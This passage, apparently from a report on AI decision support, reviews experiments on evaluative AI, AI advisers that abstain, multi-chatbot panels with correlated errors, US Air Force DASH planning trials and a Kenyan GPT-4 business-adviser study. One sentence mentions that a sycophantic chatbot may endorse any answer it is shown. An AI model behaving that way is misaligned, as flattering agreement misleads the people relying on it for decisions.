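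In strategy, people often discover that they care about something only when they see a plan that would destroy it. A business owner may want the highest profit until the adviser's best plan closes the family's first shop. Forcing a choice from the adviser's list would then enforce the wrong goal, and a decision-maker with real authority would refuse anyway. The finding that people do better when they can't leave the list therefore applies best to decisions whose goal everyone has already agreed on.

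## Experiments with evidence instead of a recommendation, and with several AI advisers

The wildfire system improved decisions by removing options. An AI system can instead leave every option open and supply evidence without recommending one, which is close to what people say they want from AI. A decision-maker can also consult several AI systems and compare their answers. Experiments published in 2026 tested both approaches, and the benefits were smaller than supporters had hoped.

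### Miller's case for withholding the answer

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), computer scientist Tim Miller describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

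Miller calls the Prudence approach evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor examines a patch of skin that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely without choosing between them. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the system lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the patch's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the patch's asymmetric shape and itchiness). The doctor can then ask about the other two. A typical AI explanation would have given reasons for one diagnosis and against the rest.

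Miller argues mainly that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer. They may follow it blindly or dismiss it, but in both cases they neglect the alternatives. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. An adviser like Prudence would make it easier to do this.

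Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, made by someone who is accountable and has time to explore. Most large executive decisions fit this description. He concedes that people who ignore an AI system's explanations may ignore its evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than reading an answer. The system also keeps some influence over the decision because it selects the evidence. For example, listing five risks of opening a shop and only one benefit comes close to recommending against it.

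### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

For *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) recruited 320 people in the UK and analysed the answers of 290. Participants looked at sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a particular theme was present. They did ten sets with feedback and ten without. One group had no AI help. The other groups each saw either a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with alternatives to explore, or evidence with no recommendation. The researchers had prepared this help in advance from GPT-4 answers, which were right 70% of the time.

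Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistakes they made did. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. A hit is a yes when the theme is present, and a false alarm is a yes when it is absent. The table uses invented figures for two people who each judge 100 sets, half of them with the theme:

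| | Cautious person | Lenient person |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False alarms | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right answers | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Criterion | 0.29 | −0.29 |

The last two rows come from these formulas:

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The cautious person's sensitivity is therefore 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. Someone with a positive criterion wants strong evidence before saying yes, while someone with a negative criterion leans towards yes. These two people are equally good at spotting themes, but the lenient one says yes 60 times and the cautious one 40 times.

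The difference matters when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If each set of words is a proposed shop, and a good shop earns 10 million euros while a bad one loses 8 million, the lenient person earns 240 million in total and the cautious person 220 million. If a bad shop loses 50 million instead, the lenient person loses 600 million and the cautious person 200 million. A company that counted only right answers would rate the two people equally.

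All three groups that saw a recommendation became more inclined to say yes. Compared with people who had no AI, their criterion for saying yes was lower by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.21 with alternatives to explore and 0.34 with an explanation. With evidence alone, it was lower by 0.09, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not prevent the shift.

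The baseline criterion without AI was a very cautious 1.16, so people who saw recommendations still leaned towards no. The shift that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" may even have corrected some excessive caution. The advantage of evidence alone is also uncertain, because its shift differs from that of the plain recommendation by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. Participants with evidence alone clearly took longer, spending 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a plain recommendation.

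### Whether evidence makes people more accurate

Two earlier tests of Miller's idea gave conflicting results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether house prices were low, medium or high. The researchers chose houses so that the AI model was wrong about half of them. People who saw a recommendation agreed with the AI in 74% of the cases where it was wrong, and disagreed in 18% of the cases where it was right. For people who saw only the evidence for and against each price, the figures were 53% and 24%. The evidence-only group did slightly better overall and took no longer.

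That result depends on how often the AI is wrong. Withholding the answer prevented up to 21 mistakes in every 100 cases where the AI was wrong, and caused about 7 in every 100 where it was right. If those rates held for other advisers, showing the answer would be better than withholding it when the adviser is right more than about 76% of the time. The threshold is probably lower, because someone who avoids the AI's wrong price can still pick the other wrong one. Showing only evidence therefore becomes harder to justify as advisers become more accurate, at least for questions with a right answer.

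In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) followed Miller's proposal more closely by letting people decide when to see the evidence. The 375 participants estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income. Those who could call up evidence had the worst average score of the five groups, one of which had no AI, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evidence group opened the evidence on both sides every time. The group also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people who simply saw a recommendation.

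Adding information to a recommendation does not reliably help either. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 100 students to find the missing panel in each of ten grids of shapes. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students without help got 24.6% right. The others saw the AI's answer alone or with a written explanation, a map of the image areas that had influenced it, or a probability for each option. These groups scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

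Anyone who had copied the AI every time would have scored 60%, so this extra information did little to help students catch its mistakes. Students who read explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities corrected 38%. With 20 people in each group, that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Every group that got help saw the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show how evidence alone would have worked.

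When Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other students logic questions from a law-school entrance test, explanations were much more useful. Students got 48.5% right with the AI's answer alone and 72.5% with its written explanation, well above the AI's own 60%. Readers can check a verbal argument line by line against the question, but they have to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. A strategy paper is also a verbal argument, but readers can't check its most important claims, such as how a rival will respond, against the text.

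Experts may use evidence differently. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 intensive-care doctors to think aloud about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Different AI displays showed them what was unusual about a patient, what other doctors had done in similar cases, or how the risks differed between treatments. The information helped some doctors resolve contradictory signs or consider another treatment. They valued it most when it added to what they knew and suited the problem they were working on. The researchers did not measure whether the decisions improved.

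### An AI that sometimes declines to advise

A milder version of Miller's idea is an adviser that gives recommendations only some of the time. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed data from 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it displayed "No advice available" on two decisions in the middle of the series. The researchers told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they had randomly chosen which decisions got no advice.

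On the last two decisions, everyone received advice. Among the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, those whose AI had sometimes given no advice earlier accepted the advice on these decisions 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those whose AI had always given advice. Everyone else accepted the advice slightly less often if their AI had sometimes given none earlier (68% compared with 73%), but this difference could be due to chance.

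The silences seem to have stopped the self-rated experts from losing patience. When their first answer was wrong, those who received constant advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while acceptance in the group with silences rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice is tiring to evaluate, and the self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent. But the researchers estimate that this relief accounts for only about 2 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the 15-point gap remains unexplained.

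People's opinion of their own judgment predicted how they responded to the adviser's silences, but their actual accuracy did not. Executives who consider themselves good judges may therefore pay more attention to an adviser that gives advice less often. The advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. With a less reliable adviser, the same people would also accept more bad advice, unless the system withheld advice mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

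### Agreement and conformity in AI panels

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether several AI advisers are better than one by giving 260 people advice from panels of one, three or five. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Participants answered, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and answered again. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right on 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words.

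Before any advice, people were right 64% of the time. On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68%. Panel size made no clear difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the tasks.

Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect on people's behaviour. The table shows what happened with three advisers when a participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

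| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched when the panel split 2–1 | Kept a right answer against a wrong unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong 2–1 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

On the income task, people gave up a correct answer about four times in five when all three advisers were wrong. A single dissenter cut that to two times in five. One dissenter in a panel of five also made people less likely to follow the majority on the reoffending and dating tasks. When five advisers split three to two, people became less confident on two of the three tasks and no more accurate on any.

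Tsuchiya and Baba think both social pressure and sensible inference contributed to these results. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", while another described counting the advisers' answers as votes. But average ratings of pressure were under 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also gave 88 more people three advisers with faces, names and a conversational style, which changed neither accuracy nor reliance. Inference therefore probably explains more of the conformity than pressure does. How good that inference is depends on how independent the advisers are.

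### Why shared errors erase the gain

Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%, because any one of the three can be the one that is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the advisers always make the same mistakes, they vote as one and the gain disappears:

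| | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 34.3% | 70% |
| Two right | 44.1% | 0% |
| One right | 18.9% | 0% |
| None right | 2.7% | 30% |
| Majority right | 78.4% | 70% |
| Right when unanimous | 92.7% | 70% |

The last row shows when it is reasonable to follow a unanimous panel. Independent advisers all agree in only 37% of cases, but they are then almost always right, so it makes sense to change one's mind. Advisers that make identical mistakes always agree, so their agreement adds no information beyond one adviser's answer. A person who sees only three matching answers can't tell these situations apart.

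The same arithmetic may explain why a three-to-two split did not help. When advisers are independent and equally good, opposing votes cancel out, so the majority in such a split is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser. Reading five sets of reasons then takes more work than reading one and is no better guide to the answer.

Chatbots from different companies appear to share many mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were.

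Some of that correlation arises because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they have never influenced each other. The models' developers have also since replaced them. But newer models are not necessarily more independent, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities improved.

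A standard formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If *N* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*]

With a correlation of 0.77, three chatbots provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand would provide only as much as 1.3. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model provided about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters. When the ten copies traded predictions in a market, the market's prediction was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

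### Asking a second chatbot

A leader who asks a second chatbot will usually hear the same answer and feel reassured. Suppose both chatbots are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. On half of the questions, they rely on the same material and give the same answer. On the other half, their mistakes are independent. They then agree 79% of the time, and their agreement should raise the leader's confidence in the answer from 70% to 75%. If all their mistakes were independent, agreement should raise it to 84%.

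Disagreement between the chatbots is less comfortable than agreement but often more useful. In this example, they disagree 21% of the time, and each is then equally likely to be right. The leader learns that the first answer was less reliable than it looked, and can spend time on that question instead of on questions where more research would change nothing.

For estimates such as next year's sales, the leader can average the two chatbots' forecasts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the average has a typical error about 6% smaller than one chatbot's. Averaging a chatbot's forecast with that of an equally accurate person would reduce the error by 23% if the person's errors had a correlation of only 0.2 with the chatbot's. Even if the person's typical error were a quarter larger than the chatbot's, the reduction would be about 12%. A shop manager who knows the local customers can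 therefore be a better second adviser than another chatbot, even if that chatbot forecasts more accurately than the manager.

If only chatbots are available, the leader should at least ask the second one without revealing the first one's answer, since a sycophantic system may endorse any answer it is given. Giving the second chatbot different source material would help more than switching to another brand of chatbot. The leader can also borrow from Miller and ask for the strongest evidence against the plan, which is useful even when both systems would recommend the plan.

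Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, suggest combining the two approaches in this section. Several AI models that draw on different sources and styles of reasoning would debate the evidence for and against each hypothesis. The leader could then examine the models' reasons as well as count their votes. For example, if three chatbots all recommend a city because its rents are low, the leader can call a landlord to check the rents. The paper sets out a research programme and does not test such a system.

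## US Air Force trials of AI-generated courses of action

In 2025 the US Air Force began testing software that gives battle managers a list of options within seconds. Battle managers are the military crews who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, and they rarely have time to question several chatbots or weigh the evidence on both sides. The most complete options are courses of action, which set out who does what, in what order and with what support. The Air Force calls the trials DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming.

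Each trial lasts two weeks. Software companies and a team of military programmers build tools in Las Vegas, while battle managers try them in simulated combat and tell the programmers what to fix. The battle managers also work through scenarios without the tools, which gives the assessors a baseline.

### The rounds so far

The three rounds of 2025 covered different parts of planning. In April, crews had to work out which actions were possible, allowed and desirable in a situation that might call for an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies. Four companies and one military team built tools for this, according to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

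In July, six companies and a military team built tools to find the best available weapon system for an already identified target. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of this round, and the resulting article, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, describes ranked lists, often with reasons for the ranking. In September, seven teams again took part, and their tools had to produce complete courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel, time and routes. Henley (2026) gives the results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

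In May 2026 the Air Force ran the three tasks as one sequence, using different companies' tools for different steps. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes an officer who compared the crew's work with and without the tools.

| Round | People without the software | Software, or people using it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Baseline | Decisions 7 times faster, 3 times as many valid solutions, similar error rate |
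| July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds, similar error rate |
| September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under 1 minute, 97% of options viable (best tool) |
| May 2026 | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes (one crew) | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time (one crew) |

In April, the crews always worked without the software first, so they had practised by the time they used it. Practice alone is unlikely to make trained crews seven times faster, but it may account for some of the gain.

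The speed figures for July 2025 depend on the method of counting. The time needed to deliver a list of options fell from 16 minutes to eight seconds, a factor of 120, according to Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used his figures to calculate that the software produced options 400 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. Ohlund's figure may be closest to what a crew would notice, because people still have to read the list.

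The only result available from the May 2026 trial is one officer's estimate. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysts were still working on the data, but that there were early signs of faster decisions and more viable options.

### Unviable options and a 97% score

In September 2025, Claude told reporters that the software's options in the July round "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a tool that might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A few days earlier, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) had rated the same software about as accurate as people. The Air Force announced the 97% figure four months later.

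Claude's remark and the official claim can both be true. If 70% of options are viable, whoever writes them, a crew's list of three contains about one bad option and the software's list of ten contains three. Readers would see more mistakes from the software, although it is just as reliable. The 70% is realistic, since one company's tool scored roughly that in July. Ohlund said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised the score above 90%.

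The jump to 97% has several likely causes. Many of the July companies returned in September and had time to learn from their mistakes. The task was also different. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. The company with the best tool had prepared its data unusually well, putting the whole briefing into a form the tool could use, while the crews had to remember it under pressure and often could not.

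The crews' 48% was low partly because Ohlund wanted to push them outside their normal training. He gave them an hour for problems that involved ships, satellites and cyber operations as well as aircraft. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The figure is therefore little evidence of how often experienced planners fail at their usual work.

The 97% is also the best score among seven tools, so it likely overstates that tool's reliability, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Henley gives no scores for the others. If all seven tools were 90% reliable and the assessors had scored 30 options from each, the best score would still have averaged about 97% by luck. Luck could not produce a lead of 49 percentage points over the crews, but it could raise an adequate tool's score to nearly perfect.

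Finally, the September trial gave the tools little chance to repeat the mistake Claude had described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat hurried people on unfamiliar problems when the briefing contains all the relevant facts, but much weaker evidence about a battle in which some of the facts are missing or wrong.

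### Many options and little time to check them

In the July round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At that pace, an officer would have about three minutes to review roughly 300 solutions per problem, or 0.6 seconds for each. Nobody can check solutions that quickly, so the officer depends on the first few in the ranking.

Suppose that 70% of the options are viable, their faults are unrelated, and the officer has time to check three. The officer takes the first one that passes. The result depends heavily on how good the checks are:

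| What the officer does | Chance of choosing a viable option |
|---|---|
| Takes the first option unchecked | 70% |
| Checks up to three and spots half of the faulty ones | 82% |
| Checks up to three and spots every faulty one | 97% |

Another 297 options would not change these figures if the officer had no time to check them. Even with unlimited time, an officer who spots half of the faulty options would end up with a viable one only 82% of the time. Claude described the errors as subtle, which suggests that many officers would miss about half of them. If all the options share a fault, such as ignoring the cloud, an officer who checks three perfectly is no more likely to find a viable one than an officer who takes the first, but would at least learn that the list was useless.

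Extra options are most valuable when they include something the officer would not have thought of. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of aircraft when he needs to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. An option that is useful because it is unfamiliar can therefore also be the hardest for the officer to check.

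The best argument for the software is that it leaves more time for checking. If a plan takes one minute to write instead of 19, a crew can spend the other 18 looking for faults. But Captain Adam Sochia, quoted after the May 2026 trial, was pleased that the crew could complete five or six tasks in the time of one. That leaves about ten minutes for each task, including any checking. Commanders in a real battle would probably also want the extra tasks done.

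Drexler suggested that a leader who is short of time can scan a menu of options and pick by instinct. The published DASH figures only partly test this, because the viability scores measure the options offered, not the ones people chose. Picking by instinct is fairly safe if 97% of the options work, but fails three times in ten if 70% do. It would be more informative to know how often officers chose a bad option or rejected a good one. It would also help to compare their results with those of carrying out the software's first choice, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often make results worse when the AI is better than they are.

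Small error rates also add up when people don't catch the errors. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, only 67% of the finished plans would be free of errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it adequately. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls this "accept-and-forget thinking" and argues that fast information encourages it because people assume the machine has already done the checking. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output that should have been trusted. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the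 crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both mistakes under time pressure. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shapes of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

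The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the cases with advice, compared with 23% for the public. They did so nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military training and experience with AI may explain this.

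Skill at the task may explain much of the difference instead. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets' response to testing is sensible in ordinary life, but in this experiment the tested advisers were no more likely to be right, so the label persuaded cadets without helping them. An official score of 97% could have the same effect on a battle manager whose problem is unlike those in the trial.

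A high accuracy score can make people less careful, even when the score is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's (2016) finding that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer using a tool that is right 70% of the time sees a faulty option about every third time and learns to look for them, while an officer using one that is right 97% of the time sees only about one in 33.

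Serving personnel can also err towards distrust. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of an AI system that helps select military targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially when many civilians might be harmed (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). More detailed information removed the gap.

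Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in the study and warns against relying too heavily on a single experiment. Participants trusted the AI less than they trusted a colleague, but they could still have overlooked errors in what either supplied. Both this study and the West Point one also tested reactions to a single recommendation or target, so neither shows how officers behave when a tool gives them ten options and another problem is waiting.

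### What a viable plan leaves out

A course of action is viable if it could work, even if it is unwise. In the September trial, crews and software received the commander's goal in a briefing, whereas Obama's advisers in 2009 had no such starting point. The DASH scores don't measure whether a goal is worth what it would take to achieve, how allies and voters would react, or whether an attack would widen a war.

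In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes the July 2026 round as part of the Air Force's shift to ambiguous problems in which crews have to weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Such problems are harder to score, because two competent assessors may disagree about which risk is worth taking. Henley does not compare people with software for that round.

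Battle managers often lack the authority to make the final choice. Ohlund compares them to staff officers who prepare options for a general, and wants software to help them offer the "highest quality menu of decisions". The final decision-maker would choose from a list that software had drawn up and a crew had shortened, perhaps within minutes. This gives the software and the crew agenda control, and the decision-maker may never see a rejected option.

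Faster planning may also increase the force an army uses. The law of war does not require armies to attack every lawful target, and they sometimes hold back only because they cannot attack everything. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty in a day. Every resulting plan could be viable and legal, yet the total destruction could be far greater. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

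## Kenyan business owners with an AI adviser

The Air Force scored the options its software produced, but the published results don't show how people fared after choosing one. A field experiment in Kenya comes closer to showing this. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes how they gave small business owners an AI adviser that replied with lists of suggestions, then tracked the owners' sales and profits. The adviser made no clear difference on average, but it seems to have hurt owners who were already struggling.

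### The experiment

The researchers recruited 640 owners through Facebook advertisements, starting in May 2023. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Many sold food or clothes, and others kept chickens or ran internet cafés. Their profits averaged about 19,500 Kenyan shillings (roughly 120 dollars) a month.

The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive the adviser and 318 to receive free business guides from the International Labour Organization, balancing the groups by gender and past performance. Earlier studies had found that sending people such guides doesn't change their results, so the guides served as a placebo.

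The adviser was GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in March 2023 that is far weaker than the models of 2026. Owners could message it on WhatsApp as often as they liked. The researchers told them that its advice might be wrong and that they should think carefully about what to adopt. About 88% asked it at least one question.

Four surveys in September and October 2023 asked owners for their revenue and profit over the past week and the past 30 days. The researchers combined these four figures into one index. The owners reported the figures themselves, and two months is a short time for a change of strategy to raise revenue or profit.

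### What an answer looked like

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to learn about the business and then offer a numbered list of three to five cheap, practical strategies. An owner could type a number to get three to five more tips on that strategy.

One owner, who ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus station, asked how to get ahead of the many stalls nearby. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty programme, involvement in community events, and cleanliness. The owner typed "3" for the loyalty programme and received five ways to run one. None of the advice was bad, but it would have suited almost any food stall.

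The owners' questions averaged only about 14 words, which gave the adviser little information. In the two full conversations that Otis and colleagues publish, it also usually listed strategies immediately instead of first asking about the business. Among its most common suggestions, loyalty programmes appear 104 times under five slightly different names.

### The average hides two opposite effects

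Before they had any results, the researchers registered a plan to compare owners whose businesses had performed above and below the median. Otis and colleagues report these effects in the published version of the paper:

| Owners | Effect of the adviser on revenue and profit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | No clear effect | 0.32 |
| Below the median beforehand | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Above the median beforehand | Over 15% better | 0.09 |

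The p-value, adjusted here for the number of comparisons, is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the adviser made no difference. The harm to weaker businesses is therefore better established than the benefit to stronger ones. In a 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues estimated an 8% loss for weaker businesses and a 15% gain for stronger ones. Their margins of error, converted into percentages, give plausible ranges of a 3% to 13% loss for the weaker businesses and a 2% loss to a 30% gain for the stronger ones.

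The difference between the two groups is also statistically significant. The researchers had also planned to compare men with women, and frequent ChatGPT users with others, and found no clear difference in either comparison.

Earlier experiments had mostly found the reverse, that AI helped the weakest workers most. Those experiments gave people narrow tasks, such as writing a press release or answering a customer, where they could use the AI's text almost unchanged. The Kenyan owners instead had to decide which of about two dozen suggestions to try.

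### Questions, advice or choices

The results could have diverged because stronger owners asked better questions, got better advice, or used the advice better. Otis and colleagues had the full text of the conversations, so they could check each explanation.

Weaker and stronger owners asked the adviser similar questions. Weaker owners sent a median of nine messages and stronger owners eight, on a similar mix of topics. In the working paper, the researchers trained a program to tell from an owner's messages which group the owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and did no better when given the adviser's answers instead (48%). Owners in both groups received a median of 15 suggestions.

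The groups differed in what they did next. In the surveys, owners described the changes they had made to their businesses, and the researchers searched these descriptions for certain words:

| Owners who mentioned | Weaker, guides | Weaker, AI | Stronger, guides | Stronger, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts or advertising | 41% | 53% | 55% | 50% |
| The AI adviser | 1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |

Weaker owners with the adviser more often cut prices and advertised. Stronger owners more often credited the adviser, and they used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

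A discount can easily do the damage that Otis and colleagues describe. A milk seller in the weaker group told the adviser that a supplier had raised prices and customers were leaving. The adviser suggested, among other things, giving a free litre with every ten sold. If the seller pays 54 shillings a litre and charges 60, ten litres normally earn a profit of 60 shillings. With the offer, the seller pays for eleven litres and makes a profit of only 6 shillings, so sales would have to grow tenfold to earn the same profit as before.

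But one result in the table is a problem for this explanation. Among owners who received only the guides, the stronger ones mentioned discounts or advertising more often than the weaker ones did, so the adviser seems to have moved weaker owners towards what successful owners were already doing. Perhaps a discount that works for a shop with healthy margins seriously harms one with thin margins. Perhaps the weaker owners carried out the same idea less well, or had less money to do so. A word count isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, and the researchers did not randomly assign which suggestions owners adopted.

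The praise for the adviser is also ambiguous, since owners whose sales have risen are more likely to thank whoever advised them. To explain any effect, the researchers had prepared survey questions in advance on matters such as bookkeeping and new products. The answers showed no consistent pattern, and the researchers turned to the texts afterwards. Their evidence against the first two explanations is fairly strong, but their account of which choices did the harm is still a hypothesis.

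### Skill in choosing from a list

The same list of suggestions can help some owners and hurt others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser makes five suggestions that would change profit by −15%, −5%, 0%, +5% and +15%. An owner who picks one at random gains nothing on average. An owner who recognises the two bad ones and picks at random from the rest gains 6.7% on average. An owner who chooses a discount because it is the easiest to start may lose 15%. If the last two kinds of owner are both common, the average effect can be close to zero even though the adviser has a large effect on each of them.

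In the wildfire game, a second option was worth offering because players could usually tell which of two tiles was better, and the list seldom included a poor one. The AI adviser in Kenya did not filter out poor suggestions, and it presented one that would lose money beside one that would make money in the same confident tone.

The food-stall owner, who was in the stronger group, screened the AI adviser's suggestions, objecting that unusual dishes cost more to make and that customers had little money. The owner later tried a menu of special meals before deciding whether to replace the whole menu, and pointed out that passing travellers were a poor source of feedback. The milk seller asked what else to sell, took up a suggestion to add other dairy products, could not find a reliable supplier, and reported that yoghurt had failed. The researchers picked these conversations as illustrations,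 so the examples don't show how typical either owner was.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that human coaches may help provide it. Once built, the adviser cost only a few dollars per owner, which leaves plenty of room in a training budget for a coach. In their article, the researchers also suggest giving the AI the firm's accounts and having it warn users about tactics that destroy margins.

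A 2026 model would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did and could do the milk seller's arithmetic instantly, but it would still need the price the seller pays for milk. Executives are also better placed than a 26-year-old sole trader to test a suggestion, because they have finance departments. But a large firm tries few major strategies, so executives have fewer chances to learn which suggestions work.

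### How similar AI-generated ideas are

An owner who dislikes the first list of suggestions can ask again or ask another chatbot, but the new answers may be similar. Researchers usually measure the similarity between answers with software that turns each text into numbers representing its meaning and then compares the numbers. A score of 1 means the two texts match, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

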